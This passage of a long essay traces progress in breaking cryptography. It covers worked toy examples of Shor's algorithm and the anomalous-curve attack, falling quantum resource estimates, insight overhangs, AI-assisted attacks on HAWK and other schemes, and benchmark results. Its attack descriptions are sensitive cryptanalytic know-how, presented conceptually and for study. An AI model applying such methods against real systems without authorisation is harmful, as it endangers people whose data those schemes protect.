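Anthropic's lattice algorithm needs so many operations that it would be useless against today's keys even on a perfect quantum computer. In 1994, Peter Shor of AT&T published a quantum algorithm that could factor a 2,048-bit RSA key in a few billion operations, but nobody has built a machine that can run it at that size. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the largest number anyone has factored with it on real hardware is 21.

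### From a period to the factors

The number 21 is big enough to show how the algorithm works. Dividing the powers of 2 by 21 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, which then repeat forever in the same order, so the period is 6.

Dividing 2^6 by 21 leaves a remainder of 1, so 21 divides 2^6 − 1, which is 63. We can also write 63 as (2^3 − 1) × (2^3 + 1), or 7 × 9. Neither 7 nor 9 is a multiple of 21, so each must share a factor with it. Those factors are 7 and 3, which multiply to 21. Shor's algorithm gets a useful pair like this from the period alone, while the factoring sieves have to collect millions of results to find one.

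Some starting numbers fail. The powers of 5 also have period 6, but 5^3 + 1 = 126 is a multiple of 21, and 5^3 − 1 = 124 shares no factor with 21. Shor shows in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that at least half of all starting numbers work when the target is a product of two odd primes, so the attacker can pick another.

Mathematicians had known since 1976 that finding periods is enough for factoring. This didn't help them, because the period for a real RSA key is usually hundreds of digits long and nobody knew a fast way to find it.

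### Finding the period

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Nine ordinary bits hold one of 512 values, but nine qubits can be in a superposition, a combination of all 512. Each value has an amplitude, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. Measuring the qubits gives only one of the values, and its probability is the square of its arrow's length. For 21, the algorithm works as follows:

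1. Put nine qubits into an equal superposition of every *x* from 0 to 511. (Shor uses a power of two between the square of the target, here 441, and twice that.)
2. Calculate the remainder of 2^*x* for all these values at once, in a second set of qubits. Measuring now would give one random *x* and its remainder, which is no use.
3. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the first nine qubits. Take the values of *x* that share the remainder 8, which are 3, 9, 15 and so on up to 507. For each possible output *c*, the transform turns the arrow of each *x* through *xc*/512 of a full circle and adds the arrows up. When *c* is 256, each arrow is exactly three full turns ahead of the one before, so all 85 point the same way. When *c* is 40, each arrow is nearly half a turn ahead of the last, and they almost cancel.
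4. Measure the nine qubits. The likely results lie close to multiples of 512/6, which are 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 and 427 after rounding. One of these six comes up about four times in five.
5. Recover the period with continued fractions. If the result is 427, then 512/427 = 1 + 85/427 and 427/85 = 5 + 2/85. Ignoring the small remainder 2/85 turns 427/512 into 1/(1 + 1/5), or 5/6. The denominator is the period.

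Some results need a little more work. A result of 171 leads to 1/3, so the attacker tries multiples of 3 until 6 works. A result of 0 gives no information, so the attacker has to run the algorithm again.

The Fourier transform is cheap, at about 45 operations on nine qubits. Nearly all the work at real key sizes is in step 2.

### The same attack on elliptic curves

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the owner of a key picks a secret number *d* and publishes the point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a standard point and *dG* is the sum of *d* copies of *G*. An attacker can run Shor's algorithm on *aG* − *bQ*, with *a* and *b* in superposition.

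This expression repeats too. If *d* is 5, then 7*G* − *Q*, 12*G* − 2*Q* and 17*G* − 3*Q* all equal 2*G*. Raising *b* by one and *a* by five leaves the value unchanged, and that five is the secret *d*. The attacker can find it with two Fourier transforms, one for *a* and one for *b*.

Designers like elliptic curves because 256-bit keys are enough. The best published attacks that run on ordinary computers take exponential time, so the keys can be much shorter than RSA's. But shorter keys are a weakness against quantum computers, because a smaller machine can break them.

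### A sudden idea that nobody could use

Before 1994, quantum algorithms had clear advantages only on artificial problems. Inspired by one of these algorithms, Daniel Simon's, Shor designed quantum algorithms for the two problems on which most public-key cryptography rests. A 1996 version of his factoring algorithm would factor a 2,048-bit number with about 690 billion (2^39) Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1 and account for most of the resources the attack needs. The number field sieve would take roughly 2^112 steps.

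The difference is 73 bits, but the two kinds of step aren't comparable, and nobody could carry out the quantum kind at the time. Shor wrote that nobody knew how to build a quantum computer. The most efficient attack anyone could run was therefore the same before and after he published.

The mathematics of Shor's algorithm is no longer in doubt. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs of the attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256, a common elliptic curve. The proofs leave out noise, the main practical obstacle.

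### What reliable qubits cost

Resource estimates for superconducting chips usually assume that one gate in a thousand fails. At that rate, a computation with billions of gates would fail without error correction, which encodes one reliable "logical" qubit in many physical qubits and repeatedly checks for errors without revealing the logical qubit's state. Error correction works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold.

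The most studied error-correction method is the surface code. A logical qubit takes about 2(*d* + 1)² physical qubits, where the distance *d* sets how many simultaneous errors the code can correct. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) notes that the logical error rate falls exponentially with distance while the number of qubits grows only quadratically. Going from distance 11 to 25 takes 4.7 times as many qubits. If each increase of two in distance cuts the logical error rate tenfold, the same change reduces it by a factor of ten million.

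### The shrinking machine

In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, reduced the estimate to 20 million. They also described a slower version that would use 16 million qubits and take six days. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, reduced the estimate to about 900,000 qubits running for five days, under the same assumptions about the hardware.

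The six-day and five-day versions allow a fair comparison. A better algorithm cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400, a factor of 4.4. Better error correction was the main reason the number of physical qubits per logical qubit fell from about 2,600 to 640, a factor of four. Algorithms and error correction therefore contributed about equally to the total reduction.

The algorithmic saving came from a method that Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher published in 2024. It works with the remainders of huge numbers modulo thousands of small primes, one prime at a time, instead of storing the numbers themselves. Remainders can identify a number: 99, for example, is the only whole number below 221 that leaves 8 modulo 13 and 14 modulo 17. The quantum computer reuses the same few qubits for each prime and keeps only the leading bits of the final result.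 The original method needed two trillion Toffoli gates, and Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion. For error correction, he stored idle qubits in a denser code, which uses 430 physical qubits for each one instead of 1,352, and prepared the special states that Toffoli gates consume in a more compact way.

Newer estimates tend to improve either the algorithm or the hardware and error correction. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) keeps Gidney's hardware and error correction but lets several small primes share each table lookup, so the saving comes entirely from the algorithm. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) starts from Gidney's algorithm and replaces the surface code with codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses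 similar codes on atoms held in place by laser beams. These atoms operate far more slowly than superconducting chips. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses a different kind of superconducting qubit and assumes that the hardware completely suppresses one of the two main types of error.

| Date | Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Fowler and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.1 days |
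| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Gidney | under 1 million | 5 days |
| February 2026 | Webster and colleagues | under 100,000 | 1 month |
| March 2026 | Cain and colleagues | 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 22,593 | 3 days |
| November 2026 | Sharma and Lau | under 1 million | 2.7 days |

From 2012 to 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed halved about every 15 months. Gidney's twentyfold reduction was roughly on trend, so the estimates show no jump comparable to the invention of Shor's algorithm. The lowest 2026 estimates also assume hardware that is harder to build. The design from Webster's group, for instance, requires each qubit to connect to about ten others, some of them far away on the chip.

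Estimates for elliptic curves have fallen faster. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attack on the 256-bit curve used by Bitcoin would need 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. It would take 23 minutes on fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits, almost twenty times fewer than in earlier work. The group, mostly from Google, withheld its circuits but published a cryptographic proof that they exist. By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had openly described circuits of about the same size.

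Attackers can also split the computation. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, replace one run of 39 million Toffoli gates with 102 runs of 12 million each. Every logical qubit has to survive until its run ends, so shorter runs can tolerate a less reliable machine. Measured as qubits times gates, the largest run becomes 3.9 times smaller, but the whole attack takes nearly nine times as much work. Splitting alone could have reduced the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86 within their budget, and more efficient arithmetic accounts for the rest.

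All these figures depend heavily on the assumed error rate. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) finds that with error rates measured on superconducting chips, the median requirement for RSA-2048 is 4.6 times the usual estimate. The upper end of the 90% interval is about forty times the lower end.

### The hardware in late 2026

Cain and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the most advanced quantum processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have not yet computed with them.

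Reliability is improving. In October, the company Quantinuum announced a logical qubit with a failure rate of 0.0005% (Hughes, 2026, *'A new record in quantum error correction'*). According to Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?*, this is the chance of an error in one round of checks, the logical qubit consisted of 73 physical qubits, and the experiment only stored information. Gidney's design needs a failure rate five billion times lower.

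Calculations on logical qubits remain small. The largest in a series of runs by Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase used 12 logical qubits, and the researchers did not establish that the whole computation was protected against errors (Quantum.world, 2026, *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026*). Infleqtion ran 30, but its code could only detect errors, not correct them (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits. An attack on Bitcoin's elliptic curve would need only 17 times that number, but the qubits would also have to stay reliable through tens of millions of Toffoli gates.

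### Hardware-gated discontinuities

Shor's algorithm is what one could call a hardware-gated discontinuity, a jump in capability that requires both a new idea, which arrives suddenly, and a physical resource, which grows slowly. The idea has no practical use until the resource is available. Adleman already owned the computer he needed when he demonstrated the knapsack attack, but Shor's attack, which dates from 1994, still requires a computer that nobody has built.

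One reason to expect a jump when a quantum computer arrives is that large keys are only slightly harder for it to break than small ones. An ordinary computer has to do about a billion times as much work to break a 2,048-bit RSA key as a 1,024-bit key. Gidney estimates that a quantum computer would need 1.9 times as many logical qubits and six times as many Toffoli gates. Somebody who can break the smaller key will probably be able to break the larger one soon afterwards, and switching to even longer keys would delay them only briefly.

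Babbush and colleagues expect the same for elliptic curves. They argue that quantum computing advances in steps, as engineers overcome each obstacle, so counting qubits or broken keys gives poor warning. If engineers solve all the scaling problems before anyone breaks a 32-bit key, someone may break a 256-bit key soon afterwards. By the time of a public demonstration on a 32-bit curve, it could therefore be too late to switch.

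Their argument depends on that "if". By their formula, a 32-bit key needs about 140 logical qubits and a 256-bit key about 1,200. A new obstacle at 300, such as a problem with wiring or lasers, could delay engineers for years. Error correction also scales quickly only when the hardware's error rate is well below the threshold. Cain and colleagues report that atom arrays have reached about half the threshold error rate. At that level, increasing the code distance by two only cuts errors by about half, so going from distance 11 to 25 would reduce them by a factor of about 130 instead of ten million.

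The first machines may also be slow. At 97 days per key, an attacker could break fewer than four RSA keys a year. A superconducting machine that took 23 minutes per elliptic-curve key could break nearly 23,000 a year. It could also do half the work on each key before seeing the target's public key, then finish in about 12 minutes. How gradual the change seems will depend on which type of hardware is first able to break keys.

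The cost of breaking a single key would still fall abruptly. At the price Lu paid per GPU-year to factor RSA-260, the trillion GPU-years needed to break a 2,048-bit key would cost about 3 × 10^16 dollars. If a quantum computer cost $10 billion, ran for five years and broke a key every five days, each key would cost $27 million. That is about a billion times less (30 bits), equivalent to 45 years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling. If the machine cost ten times as much, the drop would still be equivalent to 40 years of progress. This would be a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, and one that specialists had expected for decades.

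### Switching before the machine exists

The users of SIKE had no time to prepare for its collapse. Shor gave everyone else decades, and NIST used them to run its post-quantum competition and publish the first finished standards in 2024. A NIST draft proposes deprecating vulnerable schemes after 2030 and banning them after 2035. Gidney supports these dates although he doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030. "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow," he writes. (In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged owners of classified and military networks to switch faster, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Quantum*.)

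Switching early also has risks, because the new schemes, like SIKE before them, have had less scrutiny than RSA. Many systems therefore combine an old method with a new one.

Switching to quantum-resistant encryption the day before the first capable quantum computer starts up would be too late to protect secret messages already sent. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now, including the public-key exchange at the start of each connection. A future quantum computer could recover the session key from that exchange, and the eavesdropper could then decrypt the rest of the connection, however strong the symmetric cipher was. If a hospital needs ten years to switch and its records must stay private for 25, the last records it sends under the old scheme will need protection until 35 years from now.

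Signatures are less urgent than encryption, since nobody can use a quantum computer to forge one until a capable quantum computer exists. Browsers can stop trusting old signatures before then. Old bitcoins are harder to protect. Babbush and colleagues report that about 1.7 million of them have public keys that anyone can read. Owners who have lost their secret keys can't move their coins to a safer scheme.

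## Known mathematics that nobody had applied

Kani's theorem went unused for decades before it helped to break SIKE. Any laptop could have run that attack, whereas Shor's attack has been known since 1994 and there is still no machine that can run it. The attack on SIKE required only somebody who knew both the theorem and the scheme and saw that the theorem applied.

An insight overhang is published mathematics that is enough for an attack but that nobody has yet applied to it. Since every attack uses some old mathematics, the published results count as enough only if a specialist could build the attack within a few weeks from a list of them, without being told how they fit together. If the specialist would still have to discover something substantial, the attack needed new mathematics, as the number field sieve did.

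An overhang begins when the scheme and every ingredient needed for the attack are public, and it ends when somebody finds the attack. It therefore can't be older than the scheme. A break a month after a scheme's publication is little evidence of what the field had overlooked, because hardly anyone had had time to look.

An attack may have exploited an overhang if it uses old mathematics, if several groups found it independently at about the same time, or if experts had spent very few years looking for attacks. Elliptic curves provided two good test cases in the 1990s.

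### Two attacks on elliptic curves

Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985. An attacker must find the secret number *d* from the public points *G* and *Q* = *dG*. On a well-chosen curve with about 2^160 points, the best known attack takes about 2^80 steps.

Around 1940 the French mathematician André Weil had described a function, now called the Weil pairing, that takes two points on a curve and gives an element of a finite field. It turns multiples of points into powers:

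e(*dG*, *R*) = e(*G*, *R*)^*d*.

An attacker can pick a suitable point *R* and compute e(*G*, *R*) and e(*Q*, *R*). The second is the first raised to the power *d*, so finding *d* becomes a discrete logarithm problem in a finite field, where subexponential methods work. Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone published this attack in 1991.

For most curves the attack is useless because the field is far too large. But for supersingular curves, the family SIKE later used, the field's elements are at most six times as long as the curve's coordinates. Some designers liked these curves because they made the computations easy. A 160-bit supersingular curve can lead to a field of only 320 bits. The quadratic sieve's formula, which also roughly describes discrete logarithms in such fields, puts the attack at about 2^50 steps. This reduces the work by a factor of 2^30, equivalent to 45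 years of hardware progress.

In 1992 Atsuko Miyaji suggested using anomalous curves, which have exactly as many points as their modulus, because the pairing attack doesn't work on them. Within about six years, three groups had separately found that anomalous curves are far weaker still: Nigel Smart in Britain, Takakazu Satoh and Kiyomichi Araki in Japan, and Igor Semaev in Russia. The curve *y*² = *x*³ + 5 modulo 7 has seven points, including its zero, so it is anomalous. If *G* is (3, 2) and *Q* is (6, 5), an attacker can find *d* as follows:

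1. Switch to remainders modulo 49, which is 7². The equation *y*² = *x*³ + 7*x* + 5 is the same as the old one modulo 7. It has the solutions (3, 2) and (6, 19), which match *G* and *Q* modulo 7. (The extra 7*x* is one of several choices that work.)
2. Multiply both new points by 6, which gives (45, 33) and (27, 9).
3. Draw a line from each new point to its multiple. Seven times any point is zero modulo 7, so both lines are vertical modulo 7. Modulo 49 they lean a little. The first goes 42 across and 31 up, and the second goes 21 across and 10 down.
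4. Divide the distances across by 7, then divide by the distances up, working modulo 7. The first lean is 6/31, which is 2, and the second is 3/(−10), which is 6.
5. Adding points adds their leans, so the ratio of the two leans is the secret. It is 6/2 = 3, and *Q* is indeed 3*G*.

On a 160-bit anomalous curve, this takes about 500 (2^9) point additions instead of 2^80. The 71-bit saving equals more than a hundred years of hardware progress.

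### How long the mathematics waited

The age of a theorem greatly exaggerates how long anybody could have used it.

| Target | Oldest main ingredient | Scheme proposed | Attack | Longest possible overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersingular curves | About 1940 | 1985 | 1991 | 6 years |
| Anomalous curves | 1930s | 1985 | 1997 | 12 years |
| SIKE (as SIDH) | 1997 | 2011 | 2022 | 11 years |

Even these figures may be too high. The pairing attack also needed a fast way to compute the pairing, which Miller circulated in 1986, and nobody had much reason to attack anomalous curves before Miyaji recommended them. For SIKE, one could count from 2017, when Petit showed that an attacker could exploit the published torsion points. Counted from these later dates, each of the three overhangs lasted about five years.

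Few people had been looking, either. According to slides for a talk on Castryck and Decru's *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman* (2022), the first proposal for an isogeny-based key exchange, from 1997, was rejected and circulated only among some experts. Others rediscovered the idea in 2006. The attack on SIKE grew out of an idea Decru had two years earlier for building a new cryptographic tool from isogenies, so even its discoverers hadn't set out to break anything.

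Independent discoveries are harder to interpret. If researchers come across an attack at random, at a constant average rate, the wait between the first and second discoveries should be about as long as the wait for the first. SIKE's underlying scheme survived for 11 years, and Maino and Martindale posted their attack nine days after Castryck and Decru posted theirs. At one discovery every 11 years, the chance of a second within nine days is about 0.2%. Either the attack had recently become easier to find, or the discoveries were not fully independent because Maino had worked with Castryck and Decru before. A cluster of discoveries is therefore good evidence that an attack was easy to find by then, but poor evidence that it had been easy to find for years.

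### The attack on HAWK

AI makes it possible to test for an overhang. If the literature contains unused attacks, a system that can read all of it and try thousands of combinations should find some. HAWK was the first prominent case.

HAWK hides the simplest lattice, the ordinary square grid extended to many dimensions. In two dimensions, the owner might choose the secret arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which generate the whole grid. The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the number 3, which determines the angle between them. Adding *a* copies of the first arrow to *b* copies of the second gives an arrow of squared length 5*a*² + 6*ab* + 2*b*². This is 1 when *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, and when *a* = −1 and *b* = 2. These combinations are the grid's two perpendicular unit arrows, and knowing them is equivalent to having the secret key. HAWK-256 uses 512 dimensions, where they are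 much harder to find.

An automorphism is a rotation or reflection that maps a lattice onto itself. In *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that anyone who found a nontrivial automorphism of HAWK's lattice could halve HAWK's bits of security. For example, an automorphism of a four-dimensional grid might swap the first two coordinates with the last two. The points it leaves in place have the form (*a*, *b*, *a*, *b*), so they make up a two-dimensional lattice, whose short vectors lead to the key. But nobody knew how to find such an automorphism from the public key.

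Claude Mythos Preview found a way. Zygimantas Straznickas and Stephen Weis of Anthropic, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack in full. In outline, it works like this:

1. HAWK's numbers come in blocks of length *n*, which are the coefficients of polynomials. Changing the sign of every second coefficient, so that (3, 1, 0, 2) becomes (3, −1, 0, −2), is compatible with HAWK's addition and multiplication. Earlier attacks of this type had used only a different symmetry, complex conjugation.
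2. The secret key *B* is a two-by-two matrix of these blocks. Apply the sign change to get *B*′, and let *V* be the inverse of *B* multiplied by *B*′. This *V* gives the attacker an automorphism.
3. The attacker doesn't know *B*, but *V* satisfies equations that anyone can write down from the public key. One is that applying the sign change to *V* gives its inverse. This turns out to be a linear equation, because the inverse consists of *V*'s own entries rearranged, with some signs changed.
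4. The whole-number solutions form a lattice with *n* dimensions instead of the original 2*n*. For every key, *V* is one of its shortest vectors.
5. The new lattice is a slightly stretched grid, with spacing 1 in *n*/2 + 1 directions and √2 in the others, up to scale. An adapted version of a 2023 method by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, finds its shortest vectors by searching lattices of at most *n*/2 + 1 dimensions.
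6. Van Gent and Pulles's method then turns *V* into a working key.

For HAWK-256, the searches need at most 129 dimensions, whereas the designers estimated 211. Anthropic announced a saving of 26 bits, while Straznickas and Weis give 24 bits for a single search, from 2^62 to 2^38. They recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each in a few hours on one 96-core server. For the versions meant for real use, the work falls from 2^150 to at most 2^108 elementary logic operations for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024. Those savings of 42 and 106 bits equal 63 and 159 years of hardware progress, but both attacks remain impractical.

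Anthropic describes the human operator of the 60-hour, $100,000 project as a theoretical computer scientist with no special knowledge of lattices. It says the operator mostly gave advice about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another kept pursuing it and made it work.

The attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Markku-Juhani Saarinen notes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that in hindsight only one modest step was missing, and Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Although HAWK dates from 2022, van Gent and Pulles submitted their paper only in April 2025, and Anthropic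 told the designers about the attack in June 2026. The gap between having the mathematics and applying it was therefore little more than a year.

Others found attacks at almost the same time. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes an anonymous preprint dated 17 July with a weaker attack, which Hengyi Luo later attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 working with little guidance. On 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Guilhem Mureau and Alice Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted another attack to the main cryptography archive, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. It requires searches in up to 385 dimensions for HAWK-512, compared with 257 for Anthropic's. The announcement may have prompted people to publish sooner than planned. Even so, three attacks in two weeks, after more than three years without one this strong, suggest that new ingredients and tools had recently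 made HAWK easier to attack.

### Searching many schemes at once

LEA, which its South Korean designers published in 2013, had been public for much longer than HAWK. Mythos's attack cut the work of breaking 13 of LEA's 24 rounds by about 44 bits. This could be a larger and older overhang than HAWK's, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain the method, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the techniques it used were old.

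*CryptanalysisBench* (Lukas Fluri, Avital Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 191 schemes, mostly from past NIST competitions. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of these. The other 142 had no such attacks, except for a few whose attacks were too slow for the test, so the team also created weakened versions at three levels of difficulty. A model had two hours to write an attack program, which then had to succeed against fresh keys. The table shows the percentage of schemes that each model broke in at least one of two attempts.

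| Model | Known practical attack | Weakened, easy | Weakened, hard | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7 | 35.7 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5 | 17.1 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5 | 22.1 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3 | 14.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

The first column doesn't measure discovery well, because the models may have remembered published attacks. The last column is closer to a search for overhangs. The five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited programming errors in the sample code and two exploited gaps in the written specification. Only the attacks on SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the schemes' design.

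SpoC encrypts messages and protects them from tampering. When a message is empty, one version skips the scrambling step that should come first. By comparing the output for an empty message with the output for a one-block message, an attacker can work out the cipher's entire internal state, then run the cipher backwards to get the key. Two models found this attack independently. It uses no advanced mathematics, so it could have been found at any time since the designers published the scheme. KINDI's designers left out a standard safety check because they thought they had proved it unnecessary. Their proof assumed that only one encrypted message could decrypt to a given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered encrypted messages can decrypt to the same key, and used this to recover the owner's secret.

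Individual researchers can now do similar work. In *AI grinding*, Lukasz Olejnik, who has no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, describes using AI to find cryptographic flaws, later with help from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. A scheme for computing on encrypted data hid its key in equations with small errors, but its own encoding could be used to remove the errors, and anyone could then solve the equations. A commitment scheme, which is a digital version of a sealed envelope, had a checking rule that allowed a multiplier of zero. This reduced the check to 0 = 0, so a cheat could claim that the envelope contained any message. In a voting protocol, the fake receipts meant to protect voters from coercion differed statistically from real ones.

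The scheme for computing on encrypted data had appeared in a journal that month, and Olejnik found the flaw on the first day. This is better evidence that the journal's reviewers had missed something than that there was an overhang, because so little time had passed since publication.

### Will cheap search cause a burst of attacks?

If published mathematics already makes many undiscovered attacks possible, a sudden increase in search speed might break many schemes in a short time. Suppose new mathematics makes four more attacks possible each year, and each goes unnoticed for ten years on average. About 40 attacks would then be waiting to be found at any time. If AI cut the average wait to one year, researchers would find about 27 attacks in the first year, 12 in the second and seven in the third. The number would then fall back towards four a year, because faster search can't find attacks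 that rely on mathematics that doesn't exist yet.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a burst would be temporary unless AI also speeds up the supply of new mathematics, which it may well do. AI can also apply new results almost immediately. Saarinen's AI experiments extended a 2026 attack on McEliece-type systems and solved several public challenges that summer, one in about six minutes on a laptop. The attack works only on certain unusual key shapes and doesn't threaten the standard version, Classic McEliece.

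Nobody knows how many undiscovered attacks known mathematics already makes possible. Anthropic's searches improved the best attacks on SHA-1, the Salsa20 cipher and the Poseidon hash function by less than a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. The gain on seven-round AES is also only about 2.7 bits, counting both the attack's data and its running time. Most of the undiscovered attacks are probably on schemes that far fewer people have examined than SHA-1 or AES.

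CryptanalysisBench doesn't settle the question, because its two-hour runs were a small fraction of the time spent on HAWK. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per scheme, its full-strength successes rose from 8.9% to 15.6%, but most of the additional ones exploited programming errors. In about 49 of the 57 cases where only the longer run succeeded, the model had found the weakness within two hours and needed the rest of the time to turn it into a working attack. Spending as much on each of the 142 schemes as Anthropic spent on HAWK would cost about $14 million, which a large AI company or an intelligence agency could easily afford.

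Checking the results could slow a burst down. Mythos's AES attack took a week to find and nearly two researcher-months to check. At that rate, a single search producing one such claim a week would occupy about nine full-time researchers. Practical breaks would probably become public first, while theoretical ones waited for reviewers.

AI can help with checking too. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, by Ben Nelson, Joshua Limbrey and colleagues (June 2026), proposed an attack that would run in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen used AI to turn the attack into a program, which took two days and a few hundred prompts. A key step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice the size. The problem turned out to be the fourth assumption.

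Hindsight makes overhangs look more obvious than they were. Mathematicians published thousands of theorems in 1997, and hardly any were ever used to break a cipher. After the attack on HAWK, Van Gent and Pulles's theorem looks like most of the solution. Before it, they had taken the theorem as evidence that automorphisms of HAWK's lattice were hard to find, although they allowed that HAWK's problem might instead be easier than people assumed.

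AI models can help reduce this bias because their training data stops at a known date. Fluri and colleagues tried this with AIMer, a South Korean signature scheme. In May 2026, other researchers had published a paper with two attacks that work when somebody uses the same secret with many different public settings. The simpler attack needs about 109 settings, and the more sophisticated one works with as few as 11. Fluri and colleagues had six models try to break the scheme, all with training data from before that paper. Two succeeded with 25 settings, using a shortcut that the human researchers hadn't published, but none rediscovered the sophisticated method or succeeded with 15 settings or fewer. Repeating the experiment with SIKE and a model trained only on texts from before July 2022 would better show how hard it was to see that Kani's theorem applied.

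## How selection and secrecy make progress look sudden

The history of broken codes consists mostly of successes that someone chose to publish. It leaves out failed attacks and those that governments kept secret, so breaks can look more frequent and sudden than they were. Some famous breaks look like smaller jumps once we account for this, while others look almost the same.

### Failed attacks and false alarms

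A cryptanalyst who spends a year on AES without making progress usually has nothing to publish. Hellman's group tried approaches similar to Shamir's on its own knapsack scheme, and outsiders know this only because Hellman mentioned it to a reporter after the scheme was broken. A list of famous breaks therefore can't show how often a promising idea works.

Experiments with AI do record failures. The five models Fluri and colleagues tested broke only two of 142 full-strength schemes (1.4%) by exploiting a flaw in the design. Most runs lasted two hours, so determined attackers would presumably do better. But unrecorded failures affect only estimates of how often breaks happen, not of how large they are. SIKEp434 lost 90 bits of security regardless of how many people had already tried and failed to break it.

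False alarms also distort the picture, because for a while they look like jumps. In March 2021 Claus Schnorr, a German mathematician who invented a well-known signature scheme, posted a method of factoring with lattice reduction and declared that it destroyed RSA. He calculated that factoring an 800-bit number would take about 84 billion (2^36) arithmetic operations. Factoring a number of nearly that size in 2019 had taken 900 core-years, or around 2^66 clock cycles, so Schnorr was claiming to cut the work by a factor of roughly a billion (2^30).

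Schnorr didn't factor such a number, though. Léo Ducas, later one of HAWK's designers, soon wrote a program to test the method. He found that most of the short vectors did not give the equations needed for factoring, and that a useful success rate would require far larger lattices than Schnorr had claimed. A Chinese team still built on the method in December 2022. The team factored numbers up to 48 bits long and suggested that a quantum computer with only 372 qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA key.

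On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm that appeared to solve learning with errors in polynomial time for some choices of the modulus and the errors. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found the same mistake in its ninth step. Chen could not repair the mistake and withdrew the claim.

Neither Schnorr nor Chen presented a factored number or a recovered key. Counting only attacks with a concrete result of this kind excludes both false alarms, but it also excludes real theoretical advances such as Wang's 2005 attack on SHA-1. The breaks of the knapsack, MD5 and SIKE would clearly still count.

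### One word for very different losses

In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (December 2026), Schneier passed on a report that somebody had broken P-256, a common elliptic curve. He reminded readers that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people.

Labeling a scheme only as broken or unbroken makes a gradual loss of security look like a single event. One version of ROLLO, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, was meant to offer 128 bits of security. Two papers presented in 2020 reduced that to 117 bits and then to about 70. Someone using only the label would date the break to the first paper, although the second removed more than four times as many bits. SHA-1 has the opposite problem, because people announced its break in 2005 and again in 2017.

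Measuring security in bits removes most of this distortion. On a graph of bits against time, SHA-1 slopes downwards after 2005, while SIKE still drops vertically. But the graph doesn't show progress on part of a problem, such as Dobbertin's collisions in MD5's compression function.

### How many of NIST's candidates fell

Breaks in NIST's main post-quantum competition can be counted against a known total. The agency published 69 submissions in December 2017, and researchers had attacked eight of them by the end of that month. In 2023, Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer with his own submissions in the competition, counted the broken submissions. He considered a submission broken if its smallest version had turned out to be easier to break than AES-128.

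| Submissions | Number | Broken by 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken after round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |

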